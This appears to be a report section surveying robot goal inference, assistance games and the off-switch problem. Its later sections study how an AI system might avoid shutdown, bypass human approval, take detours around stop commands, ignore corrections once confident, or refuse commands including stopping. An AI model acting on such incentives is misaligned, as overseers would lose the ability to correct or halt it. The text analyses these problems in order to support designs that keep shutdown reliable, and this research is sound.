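So far in this report, somebody has always told the robot its goal, as scores, a plan or a typed sentence. People who work side by side rarely spell out their goals. If someone reaches across a table, a good helper can usually tell what they are reaching for, and passes it to them or keeps out of the way. A robot can try to do the same by treating the person's intent as a hidden state and their actions as evidence about it.

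The usual method is Bayesian inverse planning. An ordinary planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. In inverse planning, the robot works out what the person would probably do under each goal they might have, then shifts its belief towards the goals that best predicted what they did.

### Inferring a goal from actions

The robot needs a prior, P(g), which is the probability it gives to each goal g before the person does anything. It also needs a model of how people act on their goals. The standard one is

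P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ that the person could take in state s. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a and then pursuing g as efficiently as possible. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use this model to help a small drone avoid a person who is walking through a room. In their version, Q is lower the further the person would have to walk in total, so a step in the wrong direction has a lower value than a step in the right one.

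Someone who fits the formula is called Boltzmann-rational. They are more likely to choose better actions, and β sets how much more likely. If β is 0, they choose at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

After n actions, the robot's posterior belief is

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g),

scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

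Suppose that a person at the table wants either the wine glass on the left or the can of fish on the right, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. At each step the person's hand moves left or right. If they want the glass, a step to the left is worth 2 units more than a step to the right. If they want the can, it is worth 2 units less. With β at 1, the probability of a step to the left is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 for someone who wants the glass and 0.12 for someone who wants the can. The hand moves left, so

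P(glass) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

| Steps towards the glass | P(glass), β = 1 | P(glass), β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

Each step multiplies the odds in favour of the glass by e^(2β), so halving β doubles the number of steps the robot needs to reach the same confidence. If the designer sets β too high, the robot becomes confident on too little evidence, but if β is too low, the person may pick up the glass before the robot is sure.

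The prior matters most at the start. If this person usually chooses the glass, so that its prior is 0.8, one step towards the can lowers the probability of the glass only to 0.35, and a second step lowers it to 0.07.

### A goal that isn't on the list

Suppose the person wants their phone, which is lying behind the glass, but the designer listed only the glass and the can as goals. The hand moves left three times. With β at 1, the robot gives the glass a probability of 0.998, the same as if the person had wanted the glass. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed goals, so the glass gains whatever the can loses. The figure means only that wanting the glass explains the movement far better than wanting the can does. A supervisor who saw "glass: 99.8%" on a display would reasonably think the person almost certainly wanted the glass.

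If the phone lies straight ahead, between the two objects, the hand may drift left and then right, twice. The robot's estimate of the probability that the person is reaching for the glass then rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and falls back each time. Neither goal explains this movement well, but the posterior doesn't show that.

Fisac and colleagues deal with this by having the robot infer β along with the goal. They interpret β as "model confidence" rather than as a measure of how rational the person is, because a low value can mean that the robot's model leaves out something that matters to the person.

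In the table example, suppose β is either 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. The drifting hand's four steps have a probability of 0.88² × 0.12² = 0.011 under either goal if β is 1, and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if β is 0. The robot therefore gives β = 0 a probability of 0.85. It still has no information about the phone, but this high probability is a good reason for it to rely less on its predictions and leave the person more room.

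To test the idea, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them past a simulated drone, which either inferred β or used a fixed value of 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a destination on the drone's list, the three versions performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the version that inferred β arrived sooner than both fixed versions and almost always kept a safe distance, while the fixed versions came closer to the person. When people walked to a destination that wasn't on the list, all three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β arrived several seconds earlier.

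The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the results concern prediction more than interaction. The planner also somewhat underestimates the risk of collision. It rejects any path with an estimated collision probability above 1%, but it bases that estimate on the riskiest single moment rather than the whole path. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to make up for this.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot arm that learns people's preferences when they guide it by hand. In the example, the arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. Each hypothesis about what the person wants is a set of weights on three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a person demonstrated keeping the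 cup close to the table, the arm found the right weights and a fairly high β. The researchers then used a computer to generate a perfect demonstration for someone who wanted the cup kept away from their body. Distance from the body was not one of the three features, and the arm's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, with the lowest values of β.

The robot can therefore test for a missing hypothesis by checking whether the most likely β is below a chosen threshold under every hypothesis. If it is, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the correction seems a poor option for supervision. A correction that the robot can't explain may concern exactly what its designer failed to foresee, and a person who pushes the robot's arm away from their body needs it to respond.

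Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss a goal that isn't on the list when a listed one explains the person's actions fairly well. This happens with the phone behind the glass. After four steps to the left, the robot assigns a probability of 0.83 to β = 1 and 0.91 to the glass, so it is confident in both its model and the wrong goal. A longer list of hypotheses can make this worse, because one of them is more likely to fit by accident. Only more varied evidence would help, such as the hand passing over the glass without stopping.

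### Mistakes that look like other goals

People also act in ways that don't serve their goals because they plan badly, as when they lock themselves out of their houses. Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture this kind of mistake, because a Boltzmann-rational person evaluates every action with perfect foresight and only occasionally slips in choosing one.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, use a maze puzzle in which a character wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one scenario, two doors block the red gem, and the character opens the first but has no key left for the second. People who watched this recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the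 yellow gem, the only one still within reach. A robot using this model would give less weight to the person's real goal just when they needed help reaching it.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the perfect planner with a limited one. Its method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that a person searches only a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. The robot keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When the person acts, the robot extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. A wasted key can then be good evidence that the person wants the red gem, because a short-sighted person who wanted it might well have wasted the key.

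In a pilot study with eight people, SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the participants, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. Alanqary and colleagues extended the approach to include mistakes in carrying out a plan, and found a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. Their full model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model when the observed character had only taken a few false steps, but much better when it had failed to plan ahead. For a robot, this advantage matters most in tasks with irreversible steps.

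Limited planning also saves computing time, because the robot doesn't have to find the best action in every possible state for every goal. In the maze puzzle, SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step on average, and a standard Boltzmann method took 154 seconds without reaching a useful answer. But SIPS chooses from a fixed list of goals, so if a person is heading for a phone that isn't on the list, it might infer that they want the glass and are planning badly.

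### Combining words with actions

People often speak while they act, and their words and actions can clarify each other. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that uses both as evidence of what a person wants. In one scenario, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives without saying how many. CLIPS can infer the number from the plates.

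CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, covering what they will do themselves and what the assistant should do. The person acts on their part and sometimes mentions a few important steps. An LLM estimates how likely someone would be to use the words they did if they had those steps in mind. With π for the joint plan, the belief is

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π [ P(words | s, π) × P(person's action | s, π) ],

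where the product runs over the steps so far. The language model only scores the wording, and inverse planning does the rest.

At the table, a step to the left gave odds of 7.4 to 1 that the person wanted the glass rather than the fish. If the person then says "I'm still hungry", and someone who wants the fish is three times as likely to say this as someone who wants the glass, the odds fall to about 2.5 to 1. The probability that the person wants the glass is then 0.71.

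The formula leaves out the robot's own actions, although they are part of the joint plan. Including them could lead the robot to mistake its own behaviour for evidence of what the person wants. Suppose someone who wanted the fish would expect the robot to fetch a tin opener, while someone who wanted the glass would expect it to stay still. The robot is unsure, so it waits. If it treated its own stillness as evidence, and stillness was twice as likely under the plan for the glass, two turns of waiting would raise the probability of the glass from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the person had done nothing. The robot would then conclude that nobody needed its help and keep waiting.

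The robot would be wrong to treat its own hesitation as evidence of the person's plan, because it hesitated out of its own uncertainty. An outside observer who assumed that the robot and the person were following a shared plan could learn from the actions of both. But the robot has to treat its own actions as interventions, which change the situation but carry no information about why the person wants something. It can still learn from how the person responds to those actions.

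Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 household problems and 30 problems with keys and gems. The table gives the average probability that CLIPS assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people judged the first set of problems and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Their goal judgements correlated at 0.93 with those of CLIPS. However, they judged animated scenarios and did not work with the assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much CLIPS helped with a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. A real person who changed their mind or spoke carelessly would be a harder test.

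### Goals that nobody listed

CLIPS checked every possible goal in each problem, of which there were at most a dozen, but a kitchen allows far more dishes than anyone could list. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, suggest how people infer goals when there are so many possibilities. They asked 100 participants to guess which word somebody was building from lettered blocks, with between 145 and 807 possible words in each round. Their model proposes words that would complete what is already on the table, then uses inverse planning to remove those that no longer make sense. For example, "ink" suggests "pink", but the model drops "pink" if the builder has put another letter on top of the "p". This model matched people's guesses better than one that skipped the check or one that weighed every possible word.

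A robot can use an LLM to propose goals a person might have. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system for a robot that cooks with a person. The person states a loose preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and starts cooking. After each action, an LLM suggests dishes that fit both the request and the actions so far, and scores them. BALI drops dishes that no longer fit and adds new ones.

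To choose its own action, the robot looks a few steps ahead and, for each possible action, adds up how strongly each plausible dish and stated preference supports it. An action that suits several dishes gets a high total, so the robot can boil water before it knows which pasta sauce the person wants.

The robot may also ask a question. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is 0 if it is certain and log n if all n goals are equally likely. Interrupting the person has a cost C, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks if

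H > C × log n.

Dividing both sides by log n shows that C is a threshold on the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. Suppose that C is 1 immediately after a question and falls by 0.12 per step to a minimum of 0.4. If the robot gives three dishes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its entropy is 94% of the maximum. It stays silent at first, but one step later C is 0.88 and it asks again. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 36% of the maximum, which is below the minimum value of C, so the robot never asks.

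The robot picks the question it expects to reduce the entropy most. "Warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a fruit parfait, while "Do you want fruit?" would not. To simplify the calculation, BALI treats every answer as equally likely, even if the robot already has a strong favourite.

The rule ignores how serious a mistake would be. A robot that is 90% sure of the dish would stay silent even if the remaining 10% included the possibility that a guest has a nut allergy, and it might interrupt to ask about the colour of a sauce. The scores in the table-clearing task do take the seriousness of a mistake into account. Conformal prediction, which gives a robot a set of options at a chosen error rate, is another way to decide when to ask.

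Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the robot did not know the 30 possible recipes. A mistake is an extra step that the robot's actions added to the recipe.

| Method | Top guess correct | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small LLM | 75.2% | 4.1 |
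| BALI with questions, larger LLM | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was hardly better than the dialogue-based method's, but BALI made about a third as many mistakes. The true dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, so it probably avoided mistakes by choosing actions that suit several dishes. Adding about two questions per session then did the most to improve the guesses. With the small LLM, knowing the 30 recipes in advance cut the mistakes from 4.1 to 1.6, which shows how much harder the open-ended version is.

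Most of the testing used simulated cooks, which never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm and members of their research group who had not worked on the project. These participants used mock ingredients and said aloud what they were doing, so the robot did not have to recognise their actions. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. In one trial, the participant asked for something quick and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in. The experiments don't show whether people would find two questions per meal helpful or irritating.

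### Recognising what the person is about to do

All of these methods assume the robot can identify the person's actions. To help in time, it may also have to predict an action before it starts. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a vision-language model does this. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, first-person video from two collections of kitchen recordings and asked for the ten most likely next actions.

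On the easier collection, the model's top prediction was right about 16% of the time, and the true action was among its ten predictions in at most 49% of cases. On the harder one, the best figures were 3% and 12%. Many different actions can follow the same few seconds of video, so nobody should expect accuracy close to 100%. A robot needs a confidence score that is low when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

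Du and colleagues ran the model five times on each clip and tried several ways of turning the answers into a confidence score, such as the share of runs that agreed. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a single run, the gap was about 24 percentage points on the easier collection of clips. Combining the five runs widened it to between 60 and 70 points. The model often gave the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between runs was poor evidence that the answer was right.

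The choice of score can change what the robot does. In one example, a person was about to close a fridge. With the same confidence threshold, one method left "remove food" as the only candidate, so the robot would have prepared for the wrong action. Another method kept three candidates, including the right one, so the robot could have asked the person. A single run left no candidates, and the robot would have done nothing.

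Du and colleagues tested only one model and simulated the robot's decisions. Larger models may well predict better, but a designer would still have to check their confidence on the specific task. Inverse planning can't correct a misread action by itself. If the robot treats the misreading as fact when it applies Bayes' rule, it can become confident in a goal that the person's real actions never supported.

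### Acting before the goal is certain

A robot can sometimes help before it has identified a person's goal. In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same movement. For example, a person might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds corrections. The person's commands are both instructions and evidence about where they want the arm to go.

One approach is to choose the action that leaves the least work on average, weighting each possible goal by the probability that the person has it. Suppose a person is steering a robot arm towards either a glass or a can, and the robot can help by moving the arm towards one of them or straight ahead between the two. Moving towards the glass leaves 1 second of work if the person wants the glass and 5 if they want the can. Moving straight ahead leaves 2 seconds either way. If p is the probability that the person wants the glass, moving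 towards it leaves an average of p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p seconds, which is less than 2 only when p is above 0.75.

After seeing one step towards the glass, the robot with β set to 1 puts the probability that the person wants the glass at 0.88 and commits to it. The robot with β set to 0.5 puts it at 0.73 and goes straight ahead. Both robots saw the same movement, so how soon a robot commits to a goal depends on β, the designer's assumption about how reliably people act.

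CLIPS chooses its actions in a similar way. In one problem, the person asks for a red door to be opened, and there are two red doors. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want. However, this calculation includes no benefit for actions that would reveal the goal, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending it to let the assistant plan its own questions. CLIPS approximately solves an assistance game, in which a robot has to help with a goal that only the person knows.

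Javdani and colleagues applied the expected-cost approach to a robot arm in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). They treated the person's goal as the hidden state of a POMDP and compared their method with a common alternative, in which the robot predicts a single goal and blends its own commands with the person's. People finished their tasks faster and gave fewer commands with the new method, but their ratings of the two systems were divided because some had to give up control over the arm to gain speed.

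Speed is therefore an incomplete measure of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised a similar concern about SIPS, warning that robots could reduce a person's autonomy by stepping in when the person seems to be planning badly. A robot that minimises only the time to the goal does not account for the person's wish to stay in control, even when it infers the right object.

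## Should a robot that is unsure of its objective always defer to a person?

A robot that infers what a person wants will sometimes be wrong, and the person must then be able to stop it. One proposal relies on the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants. If its model includes the possibility that it has misread them, letting them overrule it can score higher than carrying on. Whether it does depends on how good the person's judgement is, what the robot can learn without them, and whether its model is right.

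### Assistance games

The proposal comes from work on assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined formally. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values. Its objective never changes, because it always earns whatever the person earns, but it has to find out what that is. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, not to want coffee itself.

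Finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state combines s and θ.

Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude from this that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, those two items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that the person values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The less efficient first move raises the total from about 47.8 to 51. Designers should therefore expect people to act differently when a robot is learning from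 them.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied this framework to a single decision. The robot has three choices about a possible action. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the arm is about to clear a half-full wine glass. Clearing it is worth 4 if the person has finished and −5 if they are still drinking, and the robot puts the probability that they have finished at 0.6.

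- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges rightly is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

Deferring is better because the person stops the arm exactly when clearing the glass would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

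The case for deferring depends on the person's decision being related to the value of the action. If the person pressed the switch at random, with probability one half, deferring would be worth only 0.2, which is less than acting at once. So a robot that models interventions as random faults has a reason to avoid them.

Real people fall between these cases. Let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

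0.6 × 4(1 − e) − 0.4 × 5e = 2.4 − 4.4e,

which is more than 0.4 only if e is below about 0.45. At this level of uncertainty, the robot should defer even to someone whose judgement is quite poor. But its tolerance shrinks fast as it becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the person has finished | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring stops paying at e = |
|---|---|---|---|
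| 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

If a robot is 99% sure that its action is right, a person who errs one time in 50 is too unreliable to defer to. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses if the person ever errs, though its certainty may be misplaced.

A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a roughly Boltzmann-rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

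Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if interventions were random. The first term offsets that loss when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the value of the action.

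Sometimes the formula gives the answer most people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could try to strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but that makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Asking also takes time and attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a penalty for both the question and the person's oversight. At the table, a penalty of 2 points would cancel the whole advantage of deferring, even to a perfect judge. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect person,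 a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty, and concludes that designers should avoid learned models that don't account for uncertainty.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Suppose a programmer enters the penalty for taking a glass from someone who is still drinking as +5 instead of −5. The robot calculates that clearing the glass is worth either 4 or 5, so it should go ahead in both cases. It is still unsure what the person wants, but nothing the person does could change its decision, so it has no reason to wait.

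*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot's reward function has the wrong sign in 10% of cases, and in half of those the robot takes an action that loses the person 50 points. These losses lower the person's average score by 2.5 points. Without them the average could be at most 2, so the robot isn't worth using, however the person gives orders. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command.

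Carey then makes the robot obey the shutdown command regardless of its own calculations, and the average rises to 0.9. This works only while the robot can't avoid situations where the person can give the command. When Carey adds a detour around those situations, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot still takes the detour whenever doing so offers even a slight gain.

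Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module is correct. Such a module is much easier to check than a whole reward function and prior, and a supervisor is most likely to need to stop the robot when the reward function or prior is wrong.

A robot can also become impossible to correct without any programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack. The structure the person wants needs the next block beside the stack, while an alternative structure allows it either beside the stack or on top. The robot gives the person's structure a prior of 0.3. The person places a block beside the stack, which someone who wanted the alternative would do half the time, so the posterior is

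(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46.

The robot still thinks the alternative is more likely and completes it. The person had no better move. The same thing happens whenever the prior is below one third, even if the robot assumes the person never makes mistakes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to be understood. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the alternative structure would place the block on top, because that move fits no other goal. A block placed beside the stack is therefore clear evidence that the person wants the other structure. They prove that, in a certain class of games, the person can then convey any goal in one move. A real person may not choose moves so carefully, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot would still respond more to what the person does than a robot that ignores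 the possibility that people act to be understood.

A robot's list of things a person might care about can also be too short. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from their orders and then did what they estimated was best. Robots that failed to consider some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. If a designer is unsure whether a feature matters, it is safer to include it.

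Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot follows its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. For a supervisor, this rule is better than discarding corrections the robot can't explain, an option Bobu and colleagues considered.

### Deference that fades with learning

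Milli and colleagues prove that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following every order. As the robot learns these preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

Critics of the off-switch argument point to a danger they call the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot could find out for certain whether the person has finished their wine by watching them for a minute. Deciding for itself would then be worth 2.4 on average, while deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time would be worth 1.96. The robot would therefore have a reason to prevent the person from switching it off before the minute is up. Once it has learned everything it can, nobody can resolve any doubt it still has, so it behaves like a robot with a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell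 and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Defenders of the approach reply that a robot whose prior includes the person's true preferences, and which learns correctly, will overrule the person only when doing so is in their interest. They blame failures on a bad prior rather than on learning itself. The reply seems mathematically right, but it doesn't help a supervisor much. People usually want to stop a robot because they suspect it has learned the wrong thing, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it has a good reason for ignoring them.

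### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a software assistant has code that would delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

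| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user can't tell which code is waiting, so their best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one. This averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

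Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more can make the robot defer less, and so can giving the robot less information or letting the two exchange a limited message. However, if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make every decision with no loss of reward. Here, the assistant would only need to state which version the code was for. The game has a single step and switching the robot off carries no penalty, so the results describe incentives and don't predict how a particular machine would behave. They suggest that a request for approval should include whatever the robot knows that bears on the decision.

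### Solving an assistance game at scale

Only small assistance games can be solved exactly, and earlier work used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

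A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block the person wants at each location and what they will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to look ahead and choose an action.

Training also required a simulated person. Simulations that tried only to maximise reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real players' actions badly. The researchers chose one that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Working with this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179.

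Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying orders: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it removed others.

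This is good evidence that an assistant can be unsure of its goal and still be useful, and that it can respond to correction. It does not test the off switch, because the game had none, and a misplaced block was easy to remove. In one experiment with the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could encourage an assistant to keep the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

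### Refusing a command

Sometimes a robot should refuse even a clear order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave the DIARC architecture a way to do so. They list five conditions for accepting a command:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now.
4. Social role: the person has the authority to ask.
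5. Permissibility: the action breaks no ethical or safety rule.

For the last two, the robot adopts a goal only if it is obliged to pursue it and is not permitted to decline. It may decline if there is danger to anyone, including itself.

In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a table and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it refuses and says why. The person repeats the command, and the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot's safety rule allows exceptions, so it accepts the promise as one and walks forward at the next command. The person could correct the robot because it had stated the belief behind its refusal. But the published rules don't test whether the person can catch it, and Briggs and Scheutz presented the exchange as a proof of concept, not an evaluation.

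In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that artificial teammates need to be able to disobey, as guide dogs are trained to do when told to cross in front of a car. The robot would keep a standing objective, such as the handler's safety, interpret the immediate request, infer the plan behind it, check that plan against both the request and the standing objective, and mediate if they conflict. Mediation need not mean refusal. If the next turn is safe but leads to a dangerous crossing, a guide robot might suggest another route before they take the turn. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate, and the robot could decline and offer to fetch a dolly.

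A robot that can refuse may refuse wrongly, so the person may need a way to insist. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that every refusal should come with reasons and propose when a user may overrule it.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
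| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The action is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The action is inefficient | In an emergency |

The user would have to accept liability and show that they have the authority to overrule the robot. This position paper is inconsistent about danger to the user. Its table lets people accept a risk to themselves, but elsewhere the paper says that a user should not be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to cross.

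### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

Most of these examples concern an order to do something. A robot that refuses to walk off a table stays where it is, which gives the person time to ask why, but a robot that refuses to stop continues the action the person objects to. Some of Mirsky's examples at higher levels of autonomy come close to refusing to stop, such as a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The robot might be right, but a supervisor who thought the fire alarm was false would need to be able to halt it.

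The case for letting robots refuse commands doesn't extend to the command to stop. If a stop had to pass DIARC's five checks, one false belief could block it. If it depended on the calculation in the off-switch game, it would fail when the robot was confident and wrong. Carey's separate module avoids both problems, provided the robot can't bypass it. The module would also obey a toddler, but a designer can address that by deciding in advance who can use the stop, much as DIARC reserves some commands for an administrator. The robot then doesn't have to judge whether the person stopping it is competent.

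The designer also has to decide what the robot should do when told to stop. Cutting all power to the arm might open its gripper and drop the wine glass. It would be better for the robot to halt the arm, keep the gripper closed and wait for the person to take the glass.

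## How can a robot tell when to ask for help?

A stop command helps only if somebody notices in time that the robot is about to make a mistake. Someone who has watched the arm clear forty bottles may well be looking elsewhere when it reaches for a wet glass. A robot that asks for help at the right moments needs less watching. It has to ask often enough to avoid breaking glasses, but not so often that clearing the table by hand would be just as easy.

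The robot also needs to ask for the right kind of help, which depends on what is wrong.

| Problem | At the table | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Take my glass", with two glasses on the table | An answer to a question |
| The robot lacks the skill | The instruction is clear, but the gripper slips on thin stems | A person who steers the arm or takes the glass |
| The situation is unlike the robot's training | Someone has dimmed the lights and covered the table with foil | A pause until a person has looked |

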